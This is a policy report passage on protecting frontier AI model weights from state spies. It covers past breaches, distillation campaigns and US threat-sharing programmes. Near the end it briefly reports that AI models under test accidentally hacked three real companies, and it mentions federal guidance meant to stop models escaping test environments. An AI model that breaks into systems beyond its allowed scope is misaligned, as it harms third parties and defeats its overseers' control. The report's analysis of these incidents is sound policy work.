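Other companies had promised less when Nevo reviewed their commitments in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security benchmark for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies may do more than they publicly promise, since describing defences in detail helps attackers. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows that they are planning for the problem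 but not that they have solved it.

### Whether any of it requires custody

Only a state can authorize deeper investigations of employees than the law now allows, supply current secret intelligence, prosecute spies, or send soldiers against a foreign force. A lab could do without some of these and still be much safer than it is today. But to defend against a top-priority operation, it would probably need at least secret intelligence about who is attacking it and some legal help with vetting employees.

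None of these inputs obviously requires the government to hold the weights. Officials can brief a few cleared employees, check names against intelligence files and tell a lab which suppliers to avoid without seeing its model. Congress can change employment law without any access to the lab. A staged attack does give officials access for a limited time, and the company then has to trust them not to keep what they find.

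Using classified equipment would involve the government more closely in a lab's work. American defence contractors keep secret material in their own buildings, so a lab could in principle use NSA encryptors or protected anti-tamper technology without moving into a federal facility. But the government would have to approve the site and the people who work there. It could make the equipment unusable by withdrawing that approval, which would give it considerable leverage over the lab without taking custody. Labs therefore have good reason to prefer commercial equipment wherever it works well enough.

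The draft standard lets a company's own chief security officer approve its secure areas, but Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. A lab under commercial pressure might approve a building that an outsider would reject. An independent inspector could fix that, and could be a private auditor if the government shared enough of its specifications.

Nevo's best reason for federal ownership is that nobody is likely to build an SL5 data centre without government support. This is mainly a problem of money and coordination, so Washington could instead pay a private company to build and run the site, or promise to buy some of its computing capacity. Government custody would be necessary only if agencies refused to let their most important techniques leave buildings they controlled.

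Armed protection is the hardest case, because soldiers who permanently guarded a private data centre would in practice give the government custody of it. A lab could avoid most of this danger by employing its own guards and calling on the military only in an emergency, as long as the guards and the key-erasing hardware could hold out until help arrived.

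## How companies and governments have fared against state intruders

The case for moving AI models into government control depends on governments being better than companies at keeping foreign spies out. Spies have stolen from both many times, and some of the thefts are well documented.

### Breaches at technology companies

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, in a campaign now known as Operation Aurora. Google's staff had found the break-in themselves, and said the campaign had also hit at least 20 other large companies. The hackers exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had known about for months but hadn't fixed. Google thought they were mainly after the email of Chinese human rights activists, but The New York Times later reported they had also taken code from the system that controls logins to most of Google's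 services.

Google then rebuilt the way its employees reach internal systems. Like most companies, it had trusted computers on its office network more than computers outside, so an intruder who got into one machine could move on to others. Under the new design, BeyondCorp, being on the office network gives no extra access. A gateway checks who is making each request and whether the company manages their device and keeps it up to date. Google published the design from 2014 onwards, and any company can copy it without government help.

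The Washington Post reported in February 2010 that Google was also arranging for the NSA to help it analyse the attack, without giving the agency access to users' searches or emails. In 2012 a federal appeals court let the NSA refuse to say whether it had any records of working with Google, so outsiders can't tell how much the agency contributed to the company's recovery. In 2013 the Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart had been secretly copying traffic between Google's data centres overseas. Google may therefore have been taking the NSA's advice about Chinese hackers while the agency was spying on it. Google responded to the spying by speeding up its encryption of the links between its data centres.

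SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into SolarWinds and hid a backdoor in Orion's updates. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so checking the signature would not have exposed the backdoor. About 18,000 customers installed them in 2020. The White House later said that the SVR then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

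FireEye, a private security company, uncovered the campaign after its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. The SVR had already stolen the tools that FireEye used to test its clients' defences. The Justice Department had seen odd traffic from an Orion server months earlier, but neither it nor the companies it consulted worked out the cause. After FireEye's discovery, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to adopt stronger login checks and set security rules for their software suppliers.

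In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China got hold of one of the company's signing keys. Microsoft uses these keys to sign the digital passes that prove a user has logged in, so the hackers could forge passes to other people's email. They read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

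The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, published its investigation of the breach in 2024. Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 and should have retired it, but had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after the manual process caused an outage. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open business ones. The board found that the breach was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The State Department had spotted the intruders using detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for. Microsoft later gave more customers those logs for free and moved its keys into tamper-resistant hardware, but it never established how the intruders had obtained the key.

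A signing key resembles a model's weights in that a thief who copies it can do much of what its owner can. The key is far smaller, so it is easier to smuggle out. However, companies can buy hardware that uses a key without revealing it, but nobody has yet built an equivalent for a frontier model's weights.

Later in 2023 the SVR guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that lacked multifactor authentication. The account still had permissions that led into the company's main email system, and the hackers used them to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft discovered the intrusion itself and began applying its current security rules to its older systems. In March 2024, however, it reported that the hackers had used what they learned to reach some of its source code. They had also taken Microsoft's correspondence with federal agencies, so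 CISA ordered those agencies to find and replace any exposed passwords.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) attributes most major past intrusions to poor basic security, such as default passwords, unencrypted data and missing two-factor authentication. A company can fix those without the NSA's help. But Microsoft, which had more money and experience than almost any AI lab, still lost important secrets to two foreign powers within a year.

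### Breaches of government secrets

The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which held the federal government's clearance files, had warned the agency about weak security since 2005, according to a 2016 report by the majority staff of the House oversight committee. In 2014 officials discovered one group of hackers and watched them while preparing to remove them. Meanwhile, a second group got in with a contractor's stolen password. The second group took background records on 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. US officials blamed China.

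The clearance forms list people's debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which makes them useful for blackmail. The files also helped China identify spies. Jeffrey Ladish said in his 2024 talk that the CIA kept its own files elsewhere, so a supposed diplomat missing from the stolen records probably worked for the CIA. By his account, the United States had to withdraw a number of officers from abroad.

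The agency's staff and contractors found the second intrusion using a private company's software. The federal government later moved clearance investigations to the Defense Department, where the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency now runs them. Sella Nevo wants that agency and one other to design screening for AI labs. A lab whose employees went through federal vetting would be trusting the government to protect their private information better than it protected that of its own staff.

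The NSA has lost some of its most closely guarded tools. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing software that the agency used to break into computers. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA had warned Microsoft, which released a fix a month before the group published the tool, but many organisations hadn't installed the update. North Korea then used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russia used it in NotPetya, which cost companies billions of dollars. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

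Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks. The CIA had the intrusive vetting, the guarded buildings and the threat of prison that Aschenbrenner says companies lack. But an internal review in 2017 found that users shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on portable drives.

The CIA's review estimated that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is larger than many large models, so size alone wouldn't protect a model's weights. The CIA learned of the theft when WikiLeaks announced it. Its reviewers admitted that the agency might still not have known if Schulte had quietly given the files to a foreign state.

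The theft of data on the F-35 fighter was a joint failure of government and industry. Chinese hackers targeted the contractors that design and build the aircraft, and Ladish said they broke into less secure companies first and used them to reach others. In 2016 an American court sentenced Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, to 46 months in prison for helping hackers in the Chinese military steal designs for the F-35 and other aircraft. That year, someone stole about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from an Australian subcontractor that had about 50 employees and had left default passwords such as "admin" on its systems.

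American defence contractors work under federal security rules, which makes them the closest existing example of the partnership that Nevo and others want for AI labs. The F-35 thefts suggest that weak security at suppliers limits how secure such a partnership can be, and a frontier data centre has many suppliers.

### The claim about Mythos and classified networks

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that he attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The hearing's witness list, in the Banking Committee's *AI and the American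 Dream* (2026), has two think-tank fellows, an industry lawyer and the co-director of a research institute, but nobody from the NSA, so no witness was in a position to confirm the claim.

An anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a weaker version of Warner's claim, saying that Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours in a joint test run by Anthropic and the intelligence agencies. That doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later warned readers not to take the remark literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. He thought the result surely depended on particular conditions and other tools.

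The testers' starting access also matters, and nobody has said publicly what it was. A classified network's main defence is its separation from the internet, and a tester who starts inside the network hasn't overcome that defence. Warner was also arguing for a policy, mandatory testing of new models before release.

Even the official's version casts doubt on the idea that a model would be safe on a government network, because it suggests that specialists had left highly secure systems with flaws that an AI could find in an afternoon. But the agencies looked for these flaws and found them before any known attacker did, which is what Nevo wants them to do for the labs.

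### What thieves have taken from AI labs

An employee carried out the best-documented theft from an AI developer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential material while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) reports that the material covered Google's AI chips and the networking technology that connects them. Neither article mentions model weights.

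According to his 2024 indictment, Ding spent about a year pasting text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Google became suspicious in late 2023, after learning that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. BeyondCorp couldn't have stopped him, because he was a real employee using a company device.

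In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department said the evidence showed that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese state. The judge set aside the espionage counts, finding that the evidence didn't establish such an intent during the relevant period (Business Today, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to repay nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

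Schulte, by contrast, received a 40-year prison sentence, although part of that was for unrelated crimes. Aschenbrenner therefore has a point about deterrence, but Schulte knew he was risking a long sentence and stole the files anyway.

OpenAI's known breach also involved ideas instead of weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into an internal forum early in 2023, where employees discussed the company's technology, and took details of its designs, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, who still worked there, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep China out.

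In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could presumably use similar tools to steal code.

Model weights have leaked through companies' partners, but no state is known to have stolen any. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Both leaks came from people the developer had trusted with a copy, which is a reason to be cautious about giving weights to government agencies as well as to customers.

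By early December 2026, no lab, court or government had publicly confirmed that a foreign state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. Harris and Harris reported insiders' claims that such thefts happen regularly, and Ladish said in 2024 that he expected one had already happened. Neither offered public evidence of a particular theft. Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this is changing as models become useful for hacking. Mythos is an especially tempting target because outsiders can't buy access to it to see what it can do.

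### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese companies have found a way to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models, for example to make a cheaper version. Distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it is disputed.

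The copy does not fully reproduce the original, because it learns only from the behaviour that the developer's questions bring out. The developer also needs a reasonably good model to start with and chips to train it. But if the stronger model shows its reasoning step by step, the weaker one can learn from those steps as well as from the final answer.

American companies began to publicise distillation of their models widely in early 2026. In February Anthropic said Chinese labs had collected 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. In April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. By September Anthropic was attributing 151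 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' live conversations through Claude and training on the replies.

The NSA, CISA and FBI published the government's fullest account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, on 8 September 2026. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, spread their requests over many accounts and cloud services, and buy access through middlemen known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes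 from.

The agencies think the Chinese government probably knows about the distillation, but they don't accuse it of ordering it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as something Beijing tacitly encourages but doesn't direct. The agencies' list of models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 mistakenly includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025, months after R1 came out. The mistake doesn't refute the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely on every item in the list.

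Government custody of the weights wouldn't stop distillation, because a copier doesn't need the weights. The copier uses the model as any customer does and trains a weaker model on its answers. A federal data centre with armed guards and cleared staff would be just as vulnerable if it sold answers to the public.

A strict enough cap on outgoing data would help, but the lab couldn't run its business under it. RAND suggested a limit of 50 gigabytes a month for an isolated network. If an average answer has 1,000 tokens, at about four bytes of text each, that is enough for 12.5 million answers. Anthropic said the activity it attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, which would use up the month's allowance in a little over four days. A lab with millions of ordinary customers would run out about as quickly.

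The defences that might work concern how companies screen and serve their customers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies advise companies to check identities and look for accounts that run around the clock or use their full allowance as soon as they open. A company can also quietly alter its answers to suspected copiers or route them to a weaker model, but an honest customer may then get bad answers without warning. Chinese developers can look for such tricks. Lohn points out that code leaked from Anthropic in spring 2026 included a routine for spoiling copies of its models.

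The government can help by combining evidence from several companies, since a campaign spread over many services may look harmless to each of them. It could also punish the copiers. Just Security published a proposal for escalating sanctions, on the grounds that the companies' technical defences hadn't been enough. But Lohn isn't sure that distillation breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. CyberScoop adds that writers and artists are suing the American labs themselves over their training material.

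All these measures leave the weights with the company, but some would give officials influence over who may use a model. The surest protection against distillation is to keep a model off the market, and if a company wouldn't do that voluntarily, the government would need the power to block the release. Keeping the model off the market would also give a foreign state more reason to steal the weights, since it could no longer train its own models on the answers.

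### How far the two records can be compared

The well-documented cases at least allow a rough comparison of how long intruders went unnoticed.

| Breach | First known intrusion | Discovery | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Operation Aurora | Not published | December 2009 | Google's staff |
| SolarWinds | 2019 | December 2020 | FireEye, another victim |
| Microsoft signing key | May 2023 | June 2023 | The State Department, a customer |
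| Microsoft executives' email | November 2023 | January 2024 | Microsoft's staff |
| Clearance files at OPM | May 2014 | April 2015 | The agency's staff and contractors |
| CIA hacking tools | April 2016 | March 2017 | WikiLeaks |

Both government breaches lasted about 11 months. Microsoft's lasted less than two months, while the SVR had access to SolarWinds for more than a year. Six cases are far too few for a meaningful average, and people wrote about these six because they were so bad. But they don't suggest that government networks are better watched than those of large technology companies. Outsiders also discovered several of the breaches, which favours having companies and agencies check each other's systems over leaving a single organisation in charge of everything.

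The larger problem is that many thefts never come to light. Ladish argued that most state attacks go undetected, since most of the targets in leaked NSA documents never appeared in public reports of breaches. In 2026, AI models that Anthropic was testing accidentally broke into three real companies, the first in April. None of the three knew until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The models weren't trying to hide from Anthropic, whereas a foreign intelligence service would try to avoid detection.

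Disclosure is also uneven. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock markets have generally had to report a serious breach within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, whereas an intelligence agency can classify everything about a breach. Suppose, hypothetically, that spies steal from a company and an agency ten times each. The company discovers six of the thefts and discloses three, while the agency discovers three and discloses one. Judged by disclosed thefts, the agency would look three times as safe, although spies had stolen from both equally often.

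Successful defences are even harder to count. Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring physical login keys in early 2017. Companies seldom publish anything so specific, and this was Google's own claim about one kind of attack. An agency that has kept a secret for 30 years usually can't say so without revealing that the secret exists. The public record therefore can't show how often companies or governments keep state intruders out.

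Foreign states also don't try equally hard against every target. The NSA and the CIA hold secrets that a rival would spend heavily to get, so a breach there may be weaker evidence of incompetence than a similar breach at an ordinary company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds operation, which would put the attackers in the class that SL5 is meant to withstand. But Microsoft was one of the victims and had reason to stress the attackers' strength. If Smith was right, SolarWinds is one of the few public examples of a private company facing the kind of attack that Aschenbrenner expects against AI labs, and both the company and the federal government missed it for months.

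## Threat intelligence and voluntary help from governments

Outsiders discovered several of the breaches described in the last section. Intelligence agencies are well placed to find breaches because they break into foreign hackers' computers and sometimes see what the hackers have stolen. American agencies have warned private companies for years without taking control of the companies' systems, so there is some record of how well this mildest form of help works. The programmes specifically for AI labs are much newer, and some may not exist yet.

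### How a warning reaches a company

Suppose the NSA is watching a server abroad that Chinese hackers use, and sees files arriving from an American AI lab. If it sent the lab its full report, a spy or a careless employee there might reveal to the hackers that the NSA was inside their server. So analysts remove anything that points to the source, and the unclassified version may contain little more than an internet address and a date.

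The FBI often delivers the warning. Its agents work out who owns the affected machines and phone or visit the company. Staff can then search their records for the suspicious address, a kind of clue that security specialists call an indicator. If they find anything, the company can hire a commercial incident team or ask the FBI or CISA for specialists.

Officials normally access a company's machines only with its permission, but a court can authorise them to do so without it. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned servers running Microsoft email software, without first asking the owners.

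CISA offers help to the widest range of companies. It publishes advice and scans their internet-facing systems for known flaws free of charge. Since 2021 it has also run the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which agencies and large technology companies exchange warnings and plan for attacks. In January 2025, after two exercises with AI companies, the group published a playbook for voluntarily reporting AI security incidents.

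The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers more help, but to fewer companies. Firms that work for the Pentagon, including subcontractors, can get unpublished threat intelligence, scans of their exposed systems and a service that blocks connections to malicious websites. In 2023 the NSA added an AI Security Center, which has published advice on running AI systems securely. A lab with no defence work can read the advice but may not qualify for the services. A lab that lost its military contracts could therefore lose some of its protection, even if no official intended that.

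Companies also warn each other about attacks. Banks set up one of the first information sharing and analysis centres in 1999, and many industries now have one. When a member reports an attack, the centre can send the others technical details that help them detect it, without naming the victim. AI labs do something similar through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A lab can take part without telling the government anything, but the forum can't gather intelligence by spying abroad, as governments can.

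### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

When a company reports an intrusion, its customers may sue over personal data in the report, and its regulators may use the report against it. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these legal risks.

The Act shields companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems for security, and over sharing personal information that relates to a threat. It also exempts their sharing with each other from antitrust law, and exempts the shared material from public-records requests. A company can share a trade secret without losing legal protection for it. *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, adds that federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

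The statute also lets agencies use shared data to prevent deaths or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including espionage and the theft of trade secrets. They may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities. A lab that fears foreign spies has little reason to object to its data being used to prosecute espionage. It can also report a stolen password without revealing anything about its models.

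Congress also tried to limit the military's role. To get full protection from lawsuits, a company generally has to send its reports through the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA. The president may set up another channel, but not at the Pentagon or the NSA. But Homeland Security passes the indicators on to other agencies, including the Pentagon, so a lab that uses this channel can't choose which officials see its report.

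The Act doesn't authorize agencies to compel reports, or to withhold indicators from a company because it hasn't supplied any. This removes one obvious way to use warnings as leverage, but it doesn't clearly stop an agency from withholding them from a lab for another reason, such as the lab's refusal to let the military use its model.

The Act may also be a poor fit for distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Chinese developers who used false identities to copy American models probably did more than that, but a cautious lawyer might still hesitate to tell a lab that the Act protects everything it wants to share about them.

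The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, until Congress revived it on 12 November. That extension expired on 30 January 2026, and on 3 February President Trump signed a retroactive renewal to the end of September (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*, the February renewal changed only the expiry date. A stopgap budget law then extended the Act again, to 11 December 2026.

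The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders in November to support that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a free speech provision. The defence bill's future is uncertain after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

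It's unclear how much a permanent lapse would matter. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged that the 2025 lapse had a limited effect on actual sharing. But companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore their protection. If so, the brief lapse is weak evidence of what they would do if the Act expired permanently.

### What the government has built for AI labs

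In March 2025 Anthropic urged the federal government to partner with industry to "substantially enhance security protocols" at frontier labs, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argued at around the same time that labs can't protect their unreleased models alone, and called for classified briefings, a lead federal agency and an AI sharing centre.

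The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took up the last of these ideas by proposing an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under Homeland Security, which would work with the Commerce Department and the national cyber director. The centre would share warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure sectors, so a power company that uses AI might benefit as much as a lab that builds it. More than a year later, the centre apparently hadn't opened.

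Trump ordered something much closer to what the labs need in June 2026. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include:

- threat intelligence and help with vetting staff;
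- joint exercises in which teams attack AI systems to find their weaknesses;
- security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and digital protection for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence suppliers.

This covers a large part of what Sella Nevo proposed in 2025, and the companies keep possession of their models. But the agencies can choose which kinds of help to offer, and a company can't sue them for failing to offer any. The deadline passed in October with no public sign of whether any partnership had begun.

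The memo also tells the national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or significantly change it without federal approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memo's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the memo lists "threat intelligence sharing" as a possible reason for one.

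A lab that fought the Pentagon over the use of its model might therefore need a waiver to keep exchanging threat intelligence under a federal contract. The rule concerns contracts, so the FBI could presumably still tell the lab about a break-in. But the memo ties security help to officials' demands for reliable use of the models more closely than the 2015 Act does.

A separate executive order in June created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. Engineers from government and industry check the reports, remove duplicates and decide which flaws to fix first, a White House official told CNN (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). CISA and the Treasury had Gold Eagle's reporting tool running by August, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Labs use much of the same software as everyone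 else, so they benefit when its flaws are fixed. But Gold Eagle wasn't set up to catch people stealing model weights. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) also say Gold Eagle depends on the protections in the 2015 Act.

In August the White House also briefed companies on secret safety measures, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported. They discussed the framework for voluntary pre-release reviews, and only participating companies would see its details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Evaluating a model shows a government what a thief would gain by stealing it, but doesn't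 make the theft harder.

In October, CISA, the NSA and other agencies published voluntary guidance for frontier developers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed advice on securing the environments where labs test models. The guidance is mainly meant to stop models from escaping, but some of its controls may also obstruct thieves, since a test environment with fewer outside connections gives an intruder fewer ways in.

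That month the administration also assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to develop protocols for reporting breaches. Such protocols could help agencies spot a campaign against several labs at once. They would also make the Pentagon, a major AI customer, one of the first to learn about a lab's weaknesses.

| Programme | Status in late 2026 | What a lab could get from it |
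|---|---|---|
| FBI, CISA and NSA services | Running | Warnings, scans and incident help, with some NSA services only for defence suppliers |
| Gold Eagle | Running | Checked reports of software flaws |
| Guidance on test environments | Published | Voluntary advice |
| Confidential framework | Finished but unpublished | Evaluation of its models |
| AI sharing centre | Proposed, apparently not open | Warnings from agencies and other companies |
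| Partnerships under the June memo | Ordered, with no public confirmation | Intelligence, vetting, joint exercises and data centre security |
| Breach-reporting protocols | Assigned to the Pentagon | A set procedure for reporting a theft |

Most of the programmes now running serve companies in general, while those designed to keep spies out of AI labs are mostly still plans. The June memo also changes who would be in charge. It doesn't include Homeland Security among the agencies directed to form partnerships with labs, although the 2015 Act makes that department the main channel for companies' reports to the government.

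CISA's position looks weak elsewhere too. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators, but CISA had no visible role in it, according to Geller (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

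CISA has less to gain from controlling a lab's models than the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies do, so critics of government control should probably prefer it as the labs' main contact. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would open up a range of federal services. But CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and it doesn't have the NSA's access to foreign networks. A lab might therefore have to accept a greater risk of government control to get better threat intelligence from the NSA.

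### Whether warnings arrive in time

Agencies publish more figures about their activity than about the thefts they prevent. For example, CISA reported sending more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 to organisations that criminals had broken into but not yet hit with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files. These warnings can work well because the criminals often wait before locking the files, which gives the victim time to remove the intruders, but a spy who has reached a lab's weights has no reason to wait before copying them.

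Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, is a better comparison. Wiley Rein credits the 2015 Act with enabling a stronger response, in which companies and the FBI contained the hackers inside the United States and shared information with 80 other countries. The firm represents companies that want the Act renewed, and some of the praise it cites comes from the FBI, which took part in the response. The response came after the hackers had got into several major networks, so it is better evidence that cooperation helps victims recover than that it keeps spies out.

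The 2015 Act led Homeland Security to build a system that passes indicators between computers within minutes, but audits of it have been discouraging. In 2020 the department's inspector general found that many of the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. A later audit, published in 2024, found that the number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The drop shows how much such a system can depend on a single source. However, the number of indicators is a poor measure of their quality, since one good warning about a spy may be more useful than a million malicious addresses.

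Warnings from the FBI have sometimes come late or had little effect. In September 2015 an agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers had got into its network. The call went to a technical contractor who wasn't sure the caller was from the FBI, and the committee didn't bring in professional investigators until the following April. In 2017 the Associated Press interviewed nearly 80 Americans whose email accounts Russian hackers had targeted, and found only two who had learned of it from the FBI. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the FBI's records were too incomplete to show whether it was notifying every victim.

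A warning delayed by seven months would come too late for a lab that didn't restrict outgoing data, because a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Under RAND's suggested limit of 50 gigabytes a month, the thief would have about a third of the file after seven months, but might have all of it if they had compressed the model first. A warning within a month could save most of the model under that limit, even if it was compressed. Government warnings are therefore much more useful to labs that have already built defences to slow a thief down.

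Secrecy causes some of the delay. Officials who want to send an unclassified warning need the agency that collected the intelligence to approve the wording, and each detail they remove to protect the source makes the warning less useful. They can keep more detail if the recipient has a clearance. But a large share of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens, as Lisa Thiergart pointed out, so the engineer who best understands the affected system may not be allowed to read the report. A cleared colleague may then have to ask for changes without explaining why.

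Companies hold back information too. OpenAI's executives didn't report the 2023 forum intrusion to the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual. They may have been right, but an agency with access to foreign hackers' systems could have checked this better. A lab may also fear that a report will reach journalists, investors or officials who want to regulate it. The 2015 Act reduces the legal risk of reporting but does little to prevent embarrassment.

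A forthcoming rule under a 2022 law will require larger companies in 16 critical industries, including information technology, to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. It seems likely to cover the big frontier labs, although AI isn't a separate industry on the list. The rule wouldn't help with thefts that labs fail to discover.

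### What remains undone at SL5

The FBI and CISA have warned many companies without taking possession of their systems, which is decent evidence that this kind of help doesn't by itself lead to government custody. It is weaker evidence about control of frontier models, because officials who warn a hospital about ransomware have no use for its computers, while the agencies that would warn an AI lab also want to run its models.

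Warnings are also the least reliable part of the defence against a top-priority state operation. A foreign service with a thousand specialists can set up new servers for a single target, and the NSA may not be watching those servers. If the service recruits a lab employee, there may be no foreign server to watch until the employee hands over the files. The lab therefore needs to stop most such attempts without being warned about them.

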